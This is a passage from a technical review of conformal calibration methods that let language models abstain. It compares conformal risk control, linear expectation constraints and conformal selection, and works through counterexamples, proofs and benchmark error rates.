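6. **Poor ranking.** Even a rule with no safety margin, such as LEC's scan, keeps few questions. The errors are mixed in with the most confident answers, and changing the statistical test can't separate them.

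Learn then test had 2.7 points of slack in this example. The Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for about 1.2 points and the correction for 20 candidates for another 0.8. The remaining 0.7 points probably come from the spacing of the candidates. With 20 evenly spaced candidates, the procedure would stop about 2.5 points of retention short on average, which adds about 0.8 points of slack on this curve.

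Some fixes can reuse the labels that revealed the problem. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with Clopper-Pearson is safe, because any threshold that passes the first also passes the second at the same δ. Raising δ is also safe if the operator reports the higher value. But changing the search rule after seeing which thresholds failed requires fresh labels or a corrected δ. For example, if a team tries Bonferroni and then switches to fixed-sequence testing on the same labels, the failure probability can reach 2δ.

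A shortage of accepted answers matters most at low targets. On ARC-Challenge, Wang, Ye and colleagues had only 644 calibration questions. At a 5% target, LEC's scan kept 84.8% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and learn then test kept 66.9%, a gap of 18 points compared with 12 on CommonsenseQA. The corrected test permits an error rate of only 2.4% with about 550 accepted answers, compared with 3.4% with the roughly 1,540 that LEC's scan accepts on CommonsenseQA.

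Data splitting does less harm when only testing needs labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues placed their candidate thresholds using scores alone, so an operator could place them with unlabelled questions and save the labels for testing. Other uses, such as learning the order in which to test thresholds, do need labels. In the same experiment, running learn then test with 6,572 labels instead of 2,738 raised its retention by about two points.

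The perfect-ranking oracle from Rabanser and Papernot helps separate the retention lost to poor ranking from the retention lost to statistical causes. At a target of α, the oracle keeps a share of questions equal to the model's accuracy divided by 1 − α, up to 100%. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.4% of CommonsenseQA questions, so the oracle would keep 89.3% of all questions at a 10% target. LEC's scan kept 73.6% and learn then test kept 64.7%, so the score accounts for about 16 points of lost retention and the certificate for about 9. On TriviaQA, where the model was right on 45.3% of questions, the oracle would keep 50.3%, while LEC's scan kept 17.9% and learn then test kept 0.5%. There, the score accounts for about 32 points and the certificate for about 17.

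AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, can miss this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.827 on CommonsenseQA and 0.823 on TriviaQA. But the model gets far more TriviaQA questions wrong, so more wrong answers end up among its most confident ones. For an operator with a low target, the error rate among the most confident 5% or 10% of answers is a more useful measure.

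Some of the gap to the oracle may not come from fixable ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot also list questions with inherently unpredictable answers, models too weak for the task, sampling noise, and imperfect training or changes in the data as causes. They recommend repeated labelling for noisy answers, a larger model when capacity is the limit, and more validation data for sampling noise. A faulty answer key can also make a good score look bad, so it is worth regrading the most confident answers marked wrong before replacing the score.

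When the score is the problem, improving it can help more than using a less cautious rule. Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at a 10% target, with a score based on how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. Increasing the samples from 5 to 20 raised the power of the Clopper-Pearson version from 72.7% to 77.8%. Replacing Clopper-Pearson with LEC added 2.5 to 4.1 points with 10 or more samples but nothing with 5. This is probably because sorting five answers by meaning can produce only seven patterns of group sizes, so the score has few distinct values and both rules often choose the same threshold.

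A cruder score can also prevent every rule from meeting a target. On CommonsenseQA, LEC met a 5% target for LLaMA-3.2-3B when the score came from the model's own probabilities. When Wang, Aniri and colleagues instead estimated those probabilities from 20 sampled answers, neither LEC nor COIN found a threshold for a 15% target, and the lowest target any rule met was 20%.

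## Controlling the average error rate instead

With 1,000 accepted answers and a 10% target, the Clopper-Pearson test allows 84 errors, 16 fewer than the 100 that would make the error rate exactly 10%. This margin protects the operator against an unlucky calibration set. A guarantee on the average error rate doesn't require this protection, because lucky and unlucky calibration sets offset each other, so the margin can shrink to a single error. Conformal risk control proves this for losses that never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Selective risk can rise, so it needs a different method. Linear expectation constraints (LEC) and conformal selection are two attempts to provide one.

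### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to limit the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Counting an abstaining system's errors over all questions gives such a loss, which is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 if it accepts a right one or declines. Tightening the threshold can turn an accepted error into an abstention but can't create a new error.

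Let K(λ) be the number of wrong answers that the system would accept among n calibration questions at threshold λ. The rule picks the loosest threshold for which

K(λ) + 1 ≤ α(n + 1)

The added 1 on the left covers the worst case, in which the next question is an accepted error. The right-hand side is the total error allowed across all n + 1 questions. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% limit, that total is 100.1, so the threshold can admit up to 99 calibration errors. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system declines every question. For graded losses, the total loss replaces K and the largest possible loss replaces the 1.

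The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine that the operator also knew the correct answer to the new question. Let λ′ be the loosest threshold at which the total loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α(n + 1).
2. λ′ depends on which n + 1 questions there are but not on their order. Under exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α.
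3. The real threshold λ̂ leaves room for a loss of 1 on the new question, and the actual loss can't be larger than that. So λ̂ also keeps the total over all n + 1 questions within the budget, which means it can't be looser than λ′.
4. The loss never rises as the threshold tightens, so the expected loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ′, and therefore at most α.

Only the last step needs the loss to be monotone. The proof never uses a binomial distribution or independence.

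Without the extra 1, the error rate could exceed the limit. Suppose the scores have no ties, the model makes many errors, and the threshold sits just below the score of the 100th calibration error. The new question is then an accepted error only if it is among the 100 most confident errors of the 1,001 questions, which has probability 100/1,001, or 9.99%. If the rule allowed 100 calibration errors instead of 99, the probability would be 101/1,001, or 10.09%, which is over the limit.

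### Why the correction is so small

The table compares how many calibration errors each method allows when errors are limited to 10% of all questions, with δ = 5% for the two confidence bounds. Because this error rate is monotone in the threshold, the confidence bounds need no correction for searching over thresholds.

| Calibration questions | Errors at exactly 10% | Conformal risk control | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
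|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 4 | fails even with none |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 61 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 399 | 368 | 322 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 950 | 877 |

Conformal risk control has a margin of one error at every sample size, so its margin as a share of the questions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The Clopper-Pearson margin grows from 16 errors at 1,000 questions to 32 at 4,000, because a confidence bound has to cover the variation in the number of errors between samples, which is proportional to √n. As a share of the questions, that margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the Clopper-Pearson margin, from 1.6% to 0.8%, and cuts the conformal risk control margin to a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.025%.

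The error rate still varies from one calibration set to another. In an experiment on finding polyps in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In another experiment, on labelling objects in photographs, they calibrated on 4,000 images, and the average error rate was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Both averages were close to the limit, but many individual splits exceeded it. Some of the spread comes from the finite test sets.

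Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the method isn't much more conservative than the limit α requires. If the data are independent and the loss has no sudden jumps at any fixed setting, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1 and n = 1,000 questions, the expected loss is at most 0.2 percentage points below the limit.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) turns the budget argument into an exact test. The test holds out each of n + 1 labelled questions in turn, calibrates on the other n, and adds up the losses on the held-out questions. A calibration rule that ignores the order of its data keeps the average loss within the limit α under every exchangeable distribution if and only if this total is at most α(n + 1) for every choice of n + 1 questions.

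Conformal risk control often leaves part of this budget unused. Bai and Ramdas redistribute the remainder to get a valid rule that is never more cautious than the original. On an image-labelling task with only 50 calibration images and a 15% limit, redistribution raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. An abstaining system that counts errors would gain almost nothing. In the example above, the held-out losses total 100 out of a budget of 100.1, and the remaining 0.1 is too small to allow another error.

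### Conformal abstention

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to a language model that can say "I don't know". They used Gemini Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old. In one version, the model gives its most likely answer, generates ten more with some randomness, and judges how many of the ten agree with the first. The system abstains if fewer agree than the rule above requires.

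On Temporal Sequences, a benchmark with some long answers, this score led to fewer abstentions than one based on the log-probability of the answer. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two were comparable. Both scores went through the same calibration, so the difference on Temporal Sequences comes from the scores themselves.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also calibrate the automatic grader. On Temporal Sequences, a language model rated each response's similarity to the reference from 1 to 10, and a rating of 7 or more counted as correct. In a manual check of 100 responses, this threshold accepted four wrong answers as correct. Applying the same plus-one correction, they conclude that the true error rate is on average at most five percentage points above the measured one. An operator who reports a 10% limit with this grader could therefore have a true error rate of up to 15%.

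Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe their goal as a limit that holds with high probability, but conformal risk control limits only the average error rate. Converting an average limit into a high-probability one makes it much looser. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 10% exceeds 200% with probability at most 5%, which is useless for an error rate because it can never exceed 100%. They improve on this by splitting the data into ln(1/δ) parts, rounded up, calibrating on each part, and keeping the strictest threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is then at most e (about 2.72) times the limit used in calibration.

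For a final limit of 10% with δ = 5%, this means three parts and a calibration limit of 3.7%. With 1,000 questions, each part could have about 11 errors in 333, or 3.3%, while the Clopper-Pearson bound would allow an error rate of 8.4% on the full set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left the splitting method out of their experiments because it would abstain too often.

### Errors among all questions or among answers

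The loss in conformal abstention is monotone because it divides the errors by the number of questions received, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Selective risk divides them by the number of answers given. At any one threshold,

error rate among all questions = retention × selective risk

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 questions and sets a 10% limit on errors. If the limit is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, the system may release 1,000 wrong answers. If the system answers only 4,000 questions, a quarter of the answers that doctors read could be wrong.

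At a 10% selective-risk target, LEC's scan kept 17.9% of the TriviaQA questions for Qwen2.5-7B. A 10% error rate on the kept questions is about 1.8 errors per 100 questions received, while a 10% limit over all questions would have allowed 10.

The all-questions limit also depends on questions that the system never answers. If the hospital's portal receives another 10,000 questions and the system declines them all, the permitted number of wrong answers doubles to 2,000, and all of them can be answers to the original 10,000 questions.

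This limit suits an operator who needs to cap the total number of mistakes, such as a support team that can handle ten complaints per hundred requests. It can also limit average selective risk if retention is known to be high enough. For example, a 6% limit over all questions keeps average selective risk at or below 10% if mean retention is at least 60%. If mean retention is 40%, the same limit only guarantees a risk of at most 15%.

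### Linear expectation constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues aim directly at selective risk. With A = 1 for an accepted answer and E = 1 for a wrong one, the requirement is

mean(A × E) / mean(A) ≤ α

As long as the system accepts some answers, multiplying both sides by mean(A) and collecting the terms gives

mean(A × E − αA) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is now the mean linear loss. The loss is 1 − α for an accepted error, −α for an accepted correct answer and 0 for an abstention. If N calibration answers fall at or below the threshold and K of them are wrong, the losses sum to K − αN.

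LEC sorts the calibration answers from lowest to highest uncertainty score and accepts the longest run from the start of the list for which

K − αN ≤ −1

or equivalently K + 1 ≤ αN. The −1 leaves room for the new question, as in conformal risk control. A linear loss can't exceed 1 − α, so the same reasoning would need only −(1 − α), and LEC rounds this to a slightly more cautious number. With 1,000 accepted answers and a 10% target, the rule allows 99 errors, 15 more than Clopper-Pearson.

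LEC also needs much less data before it accepts anything. With no errors, it needs N ≥ 1/α accepted answers, which is 10 at a 10% target and 20 at 5%. Clopper-Pearson with δ = 5% needs 29 and 59. Each error raises LEC's requirement by another 1/α accepted answers. Ten correct answers are weak evidence, though, because a threshold with a true selective risk of 20% produces ten in a row about 11% of the time.

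### A scan by hand

Suppose there are 12 calibration answers and a 25% target. A correct answer then contributes −0.25 and a wrong one +0.75.

| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Running sum | At most −1? | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.25 | no | 0% |
| 2 | right | −0.50 | no | 0% |
| 3 | right | −0.75 | no | 0% |
| 4 | right | −1.00 | yes | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | −0.25 | no | 20% |
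| 6 | right | −0.50 | no | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | −0.75 | no | 14.3% |
| 8 | right | −1.00 | yes | 12.5% |
| 9 | right | −1.25 | yes | 11.1% |
| 10 | wrong | −0.50 | no | 20% |
| 11 | right | −0.75 | no | 18.2% |
| 12 | wrong | 0.00 | no | 25% |

The longest run that passes has nine answers, so the threshold is the ninth answer's score. A rule without the correction would accept all 12, because their observed error rate is exactly 25%. The scan has to continue past failures, because stopping at the fifth answer would keep only four.

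A threshold accepts or rejects tied answers together, so the scan should add all answers with the same score before checking the sum. The paper's formula defines the threshold as the upper limit of all values that pass. In this example, every value from the ninth score up to just below the tenth passes, so the upper limit is the tenth score, and using it would accept the tenth answer. An implementation should instead use the last calibration score that passes. The difference hardly matters for continuous scores, since a new question's score almost never equals the tenth score exactly. It matters more for scores based on a handful of sampled answers, where many questions can share one value.

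### What the LEC theorem claims

Wang, Aniri and colleagues state that LEC's threshold meets the average guarantee if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. The statement is vacuous if the system never accepts an answer.

The proof partly follows conformal risk control. It averages the linear loss over all n + 1 questions at the fitted threshold λ̂, uses the −1 to cover the new question, and concludes that the mean is at most zero. But λ̂ is computed from the n calibration questions alone, so the new question is not interchangeable with the others at that threshold. Conformal risk control handles this by comparing λ̂ with λ′, which depends on all n + 1 questions in the same way, and then using the monotonicity of the loss. The linear loss isn't monotone, because accepting another correct answer lowers it. A counterexample shows that the theorem does not hold in general.

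Angelopoulos splits the original argument into two steps. He first shows that a rule controls the average loss if it is stable, meaning that leaving one question out of the calibration data barely changes the average loss. Monotonicity is then one way to ensure stability, and without it the rule needs another argument for stability. He applies this to selective classification, adding α to the linear loss so that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Putting this shifted loss into the conformal risk control formula gives K + 1 ≤ α(N + 1), which is almost the same as LEC's rule, so the two rules face the same difficulty.

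Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss is not monotone in the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, for a bounded loss and a grid of m thresholds, the average loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n), so the method loses its 1/n advantage in the worst case.

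One general remedy is to replace each question's loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee, but it is useless for the linear loss. A correct answer has a loss of 0 at strict thresholds and −α at loose ones, so the replacement loss is always 0 and correct answers no longer offset errors. The total loss can therefore never fall below zero, so the system declines every question.

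The rule is the same in the December 2025 preprint and the version published at ICML in 2026. The ICML version renames the target from "FDR" to "selection-conditioned error rate", which is harder to confuse with the false discovery rate of a batch, although the plots and parts of the appendix keep the old name. It also uses 500 random splits instead of 100 and reports results for a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B.

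In those experiments, the average error rate was usually just under the target. OpenChat-3.5, a language model, averaged 4.97% on CommonsenseQA at a 5% target. This is good evidence that the rule works on average for such data, but it can't support a theorem meant to cover every exchangeable distribution. The plots also show the unweighted mean of the splits' error rates, whereas the theorem concerns expected errors divided by expected acceptances. The two measures are close when retention varies little between splits.

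Wang, Aniri and colleagues describe confidence-bound methods as "overly conservative" compared with LEC. These methods are more conservative partly because they provide a high-probability guarantee, which LEC doesn't offer.

### Conformal selection

If questions arrive in batches, Jin and Candès's conformal selection provably limits the average share of errors among accepted answers. For each new answer, it tests the hypothesis that the answer is wrong, and accepts the answer if it can reject that hypothesis.

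Each answer gets a p-value. For answers graded right or wrong, their formula reduces to a count:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with an equal or lower uncertainty score) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that few wrong answers in the calibration set had confidence scores as high as the new answer's. Correct calibration answers count only in the p-value's denominator. Jin and Candès break ties at random, which makes the p-values slightly smaller.

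Exchangeability is enough to prove that the chance of the new answer being wrong and having a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Such an answer must be among the t(n + 1) most confident errors in the n + 1 questions. At most t(n + 1) questions can be in that group, and exchangeability means the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1.

The next step combines the p-values in a batch of m answers, using a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

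1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the k-th p-value with αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and accept the first k answers.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions, 30 of them with wrong answers, and a 20% target. A batch of five new answers has the following p-values.

| Rank | Limit | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
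| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

In batch A, the third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the system accepts three answers. Batch B is the same except that an easy question, with a p-value of 0.03, replaces the hardest one. The system now accepts all five answers, including the one with a p-value of 0.18 that it declined in batch A.

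The procedure in effect estimates the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accepting answers with p-values up to 0.18 should release at most about 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 wrong answers per batch of five. That is 22.5% of four accepted answers, which is over the target, but only 18% of five. A confident answer can therefore allow a doubtful one in the same batch to be accepted. Doubtful answers can also cause a confident one to be declined. An answer with a p-value of 0.05 passes in both batches, but if the other four have p-values of 0.18, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.31, the system declines all five.

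*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) shows that this procedure is equivalent to a single cut-off on the scores, as in the other methods. Here, though, the cut-off depends partly on the batch. The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out.

### The batch guarantee and its limits

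Jin and Candès prove that, under exchangeability conditions, the false discovery rate of the batch is at most α even though the p-values are dependent. This rate is a mean over both calibration sets and batches. The guarantee needs no assumption about how selective risk changes with the threshold.

In the experiment on molecules that might act against HIV, Jin and Candès also found that the procedure had much higher power than the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the size of the batch. They had to limit the comparison to 1,000 molecules because in a larger batch the corrected level would have been below the smallest p-value the calibration set could produce.

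Conformal selection turns out to connect conformal abstention with LEC. With K calibration errors at or below the cut-off and k accepted answers in a batch of m, its condition is

K + 1 ≤ α × (n + 1) × (k/m)

In a batch of one, if the answer is accepted, k/m is 1 and the condition is the same as the rule for conformal abstention. In a large batch, k/m is close to the retention, so the right-hand side is close to α times the number of accepted calibration answers, which is LEC's limit. LEC estimates retention from the calibration questions, while conformal selection calculates it from the batch.

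For a chatbot that answers each question as it arrives, the guarantee therefore limits only wrong answers as a share of all questions received. If the chatbot answers 20% of questions, a 10% limit would allow half of its answers to be wrong. To get closer to a limit on selective risk, the operator has to collect a large batch of questions before answering any of them. That is practical for screening molecules or labelling a dataset overnight, but not when a doctor is waiting for a reply.

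Wang, Aniri and colleagues point to two later methods that use the same kind of p-value. Conformal alignment, by Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), selects large pretrained models' outputs that meet a standard such as agreement with an expert. Selective labelling, by Huang and colleagues (2025), selects the items for which a model's label can be trusted. Both tasks usually involve a large pool of items, so a batch guarantee suits them.

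*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that conformal p-values are more conservative than the ideal ones they approximate, which can reduce the number of good items selected. One cause is that a new item's true outcome is unknown, so the method substitutes the cut-off between good and bad outcomes. For a numerical outcome, such as how strongly a drug binds, this can make a bad candidate look less extreme than it is. When answers are graded right or wrong, every wrong answer has the same outcome as the substitute, so this source of conservatism disappears.

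If a calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, every batch that uses it is affected, so a hospital that processes a new batch every night with the same labelled questions could stay above the target error rate all year. Whether the model answers a question also depends on the rest of the batch, so a question declined on Monday might have passed on Tuesday with the same answer and score. An auditor checking one night's decisions therefore needs that night's whole batch as well as the calibration data.

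## Where the less conservative rule exceeds its target, and the repairs

LEC allows more errors than a confidence bound does, and its average selective risk can exceed the target even when the data are exchangeable. Wang, Aniri and colleagues state a theorem to the contrary, but it is false. On benchmarks where the rule accepts many answers, the risk is still usually within about a tenth of a percentage point of the target. The practical questions are how large the excess can get and how much retention an operator has to give up to rule it out.

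### The faulty step in LEC's proof

The proof equates the new question's mean linear loss at the fitted threshold λ̂ with the average loss of all n + 1 questions at λ̂. But the rule chooses λ̂ using only the calibration questions, so that their losses add up to −1 or less. The new question's loss at λ̂ can therefore be much higher than theirs.

Six questions are enough for a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the target is 20% and only the third most confident answer is wrong. Five questions drawn at random are used for calibration, and the sixth is treated as new. At this target, LEC requires a threshold to accept at least five answers if none are wrong, or at least ten if one is wrong.

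- If the new question is the one with the wrong answer, all five calibration answers are right. The rule accepts all of them, and its threshold lets the wrong answer through too.
- If the new question has a right answer, the calibration set contains the error. No threshold passes, and the system declines the new question.

The system therefore answers only when it is about to be wrong. Its average selective risk is 100%, although a shuffled pool is exchangeable.

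The theorem fails even under the stronger assumption of independent sampling. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of questions, the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and the operator calibrates on five independent questions. All five answers are right on 7.8% of draws. On those draws the rule returns a threshold, and 40% of the new answers it lets through are wrong. On the remaining draws the system declines every question, so the average selective risk is 40%, twice the target.

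### Why a monotone loss escapes

Conformal risk control compares λ̂ with λ′, the loosest threshold that would pass if the operator also knew the new question's answer. Most of that comparison also works for LEC. The calibration losses at λ̂ total at most −1, and the new question can add at most 1 − α, so the total over all n + 1 questions is below zero and λ̂ can't be looser than λ′. The new question's mean loss at λ′ is also at most zero, because λ′ depends on all n + 1 questions symmetrically.

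The last step requires that moving from λ′ to the stricter λ̂ never raises the loss, but the linear loss can rise. A correct answer that λ′ accepts has a loss of −α, which rises to 0 if λ̂ declines it.

With λ′, the system accepts all six answers in the pool. One is wrong, an error rate of 16.7%, and the losses add up to 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2. But when each question in turn is treated as the new one, the system accepts the wrong answer and declines all five right ones, so the six losses add up to +0.8.

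With the same pool, the error rate stays within the limit if the limit applies to errors as a share of all questions. Conformal risk control with a 20% limit would also accept the wrong answer on its turn, but that makes one error in six turns, or 16.7%. Right answers have a loss of 0 whether the system accepts them or not, so declining them doesn't change this rate.

### A counterexample where safe thresholds exist

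In the examples above, LEC has very little data or a useless score. Wang, Ye and colleagues built a case with an informative score and thresholds that do meet the target. In it, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and whether an answer is right depends only on which of four bands its score falls in.

| Score | Share of questions | Answers | Selective risk with the threshold at the top of the band |
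|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | right | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | wrong | 50% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | right | 16.7% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | wrong | 50% |

Thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 meet the 20% target. The ideal threshold is 0.625, where retention is 62.5%.

LEC calibrates on 25 independent questions. The number that fall in each band determines the order of right and wrong answers, and so how many answers the rule accepts. Three possible draws show the range of results.

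| Questions per band | Accepted by LEC | Typical threshold | True selective risk there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 10, 10 | 15 | 0.56 | 17.7% |
| 2, 2, 10, 11 | none | – | – |
| 2, 1, 12, 10 | 16 | 0.64 | 21.4% |

Wang, Ye and colleagues calculated the rule's result for each of the 3,276 possible combinations of counts and added the results up in exact fractions. LEC finds a threshold on 46% of draws and answers 26.0% of questions on average. Its average selective risk is 20.8%.

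The rule exceeds its target because the extra errors from some calibration samples aren't offset by other samples. If few calibration questions fall in the second band, the sample contains too few errors and the rule moves its threshold into the last band. If many do, the rule usually declines every question, so those samples contribute no correct answers to offset the extra errors. On this distribution, the mean linear loss at a threshold can't go below −0.02 but can reach +0.30.

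The calculation sets the threshold at the last calibration score that passes. Read literally, LEC's formula sets it at the next score up, which raises the average selective risk to 25.0% because, with only 25 calibration answers, one rank covers about 4% of questions.

The excess of 0.8 points is small, and LEC doesn't fail on every distribution with a zigzag risk curve. Wang, Ye and colleagues examined 33 combinations of distribution and sample size before choosing this one. On another distribution, with five bands and 50 calibration questions, LEC's rule met its target on average.

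### How often real tasks exceed the target

Wang, Ye and colleagues also counted how often LEC exceeded its target on real questions. They tested 60 settings, combining three benchmarks, four language models and five targets, and pooled the accepted answers from 100 random splits in each. The pooled error rate was above the target in 21 settings: 6 of 20 on CommonsenseQA, 2 of 20 on ARC-Challenge and 13 of 20 on TriviaQA.

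In 18 of the 21 settings, the error rate exceeded the target by at most 0.31 percentage points. The other three, all on TriviaQA with a 5% target, had error rates of 6.3%, 6.5% and 7.3%. The rule kept between 2.6% and 8.4% of the questions in those three settings, so each threshold was based on few calibration answers.

The figure of 21 in 60 makes LEC look safer than it is, because in 24 of the settings the model's error rate on all questions was already below the target, so the rule could accept nearly everything. LEC exceeded its target in 21 of the remaining 36. A rule calibrated to land almost exactly on its target should end up slightly above it about half the time.

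These counts can't show whether the average guarantee holds, because every split draws on the same fixed pool of questions and the results describe only that pool, not the population it came from. Wang, Ye and colleagues calculated intervals for the variation between splits, and in four settings, all on TriviaQA, the whole interval lay above the target. They present this as a description, not a test. The 39 settings at or below the target don't prove the guarantee either. The exact calculation for the four bands does refute the theorem. The benchmarks suggest that the excess is usually too small to matter unless the rule accepts few answers.

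### Stability as a substitute for monotonicity

The stability condition that Angelopoulos proposed in February 2026 compares two averages over the same n + 1 questions:

- the held-out average, where each question's loss comes from a threshold fitted to the other n questions
- the full-data average, where every loss comes from one reference threshold fitted to all n + 1 questions.

A rule is β-stable if the mean of the held-out average is at most β above the mean of the full-data average. By the theorem, if the reference threshold has a mean loss of at most α − β, the deployed rule has a mean loss of at most α.

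In the proof, each held-out question is treated like a new question, because its threshold is fitted to the n others. Under exchangeability, the average held-out loss therefore has the same mean as the new question's loss, and stability limits how far that mean can exceed the expected loss at the reference threshold. When the loss is monotone, β is zero and the theorem gives the usual guarantee of conformal risk control.

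The earlier examples fail because they are unstable. In the pool of six, the full-data average is −0.2/6, or −0.033, and the held-out average is 0.8/6, or +0.133, so the gap is 0.167. For the four bands, Wang, Ye and colleagues calculated a mean full-data average of −0.0227 and a gap of 0.0248. Their sum, +0.0021, is the mean linear loss that corresponds to the 20.8% selective risk.

To use the theorem, an operator needs a value for β. For selective classification, Angelopoulos bounds it by how far the threshold can move. Let J be the largest number of ranks that the threshold shifts when one question is removed. Only questions between the old and new positions change from accepted to declined or back, and each change affects the loss by at most the larger of α and 1 − α. This gives

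β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × mean(J) / (n + 1)

With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration questions and an average J of 5, the bound is 0.9 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues tighten it by separating shifts that accept more answers, which contribute at most 1 − α per rank, from shifts that accept fewer, which contribute at most α.

Angelopoulos then argues that the mean of J is at most the expected number of positions where the running error rate lies in a thin band just above the target. A steep error-rate curve crosses that band quickly, so a score that ranks answers well should give a small J. The argument has a gap when the curve crosses the target more than once. It counts only the positions that switch between passing and failing, but the threshold can jump over a long run of positions that fail before and after the change. Between the first two draws in the four-band table, which differ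 by a single question, only one position switches from passing to failing, yet the number of accepted answers drops from 15 to none.

Converting the result into selective risk is also a problem. Angelopoulos states that selective accuracy is at least 1 − α minus the bound on β, but Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that a mean linear loss of β only limits selective risk to α + β/retention. If β is 0.6 percentage points, selective risk can exceed α by 1 point at 60% retention and by 6 points at 10%.

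### The ImageNet test

Angelopoulos tested the approach on ImageNet with ResNet-152, an image classifier, using its highest class probability as the confidence score. The target was 90% accuracy among accepted images. The experiment used 1,000 calibration images and 100 random resamplings of the data.

He estimated β by bootstrapping, drawing n + 1 images with replacement from the calibration set for each sample. The estimate was the average gap between the held-out and full-data losses across these samples, or zero if that average was negative. It came to 0.006, so the corrected rule's target error rate was 9.4% instead of 10%.

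Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then test, with δ = 10%, was far more conservative, and its results varied more across resamplings. Part of that difference comes from its high-probability guarantee. For this score and sample size, though, the uncorrected rule came close to the 90% target on average.

The bootstrap estimate has no finite-sample guarantee, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof to future work. The estimate is computed from the same calibration set that may be unusually favourable. In the earlier example of five independent questions, an uninformative score and a 40% error rate, all five calibration answers may happen to be right. Every bootstrap sample then contains only right answers, and removing one never changes which answers the rule accepts. The estimated correction is therefore zero, although the true selective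 risk is 40%. Such an extreme case is very unlikely with a thousand calibration images, but the method has no check for an estimate that is too low.

### A correction for a fixed grid

Aldirawi and colleagues don't use stability. They assume independent questions and a grid of m thresholds fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the conformal risk control rule exceeds its target by at most

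√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2m) ) )

on average. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration questions, this is 5.6 percentage points. With 10,000 questions it is 1.8 points, and with 100,000 it is 0.6 points. The size of the grid matters much less, since doubling it to 200 thresholds only raises the first figure to 6.1 points.

The excess has the same origin as the multiple-testing problem. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: for some distributions, the rule's excess is of order √(log m / n), so a sharper analysis couldn't remove it for this rule in general. A different rule might do better. The distributions in the lower bound have losses of 0 or 1, and the proof doesn't cover the linear loss. Linear losses at neighbouring thresholds depend on mostly the same answers, so LEC's worst-case excess may be smaller.

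The proposed repair is to run the rule at a target lowered by the full amount of the bound. This gives an exact average guarantee, but only if the last threshold in the grid is safe by at least that margin. For the linear loss, declining everything doesn't provide the margin, because its mean loss is exactly zero. The operator needs another threshold where

retention × (α − selective risk) ≥ 0.056

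At a 10% target, a threshold that answers 60% of questions would need an error rate of at most 0.6%. With 10,000 calibration questions, the maximum would be 7.0%. Someone who already knows of such a threshold has little calibration left to do.

Aldirawi and colleagues tested the correction on object detection, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 33% for a loss that combines missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. The uncorrected rule exceeded the target on about 48% of random splits, and the bootstrap correction only reduced this to 45%. The grid correction reduced it to 1% but raised the average number of detections kept per image from 5.1 to 8.7. The guarantee probably doesn't apply in this test, because the formula in the proof requires a risk of at most about 29% at the last threshold, and the measured risk there was about 32%.

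### A guarantee in the limit

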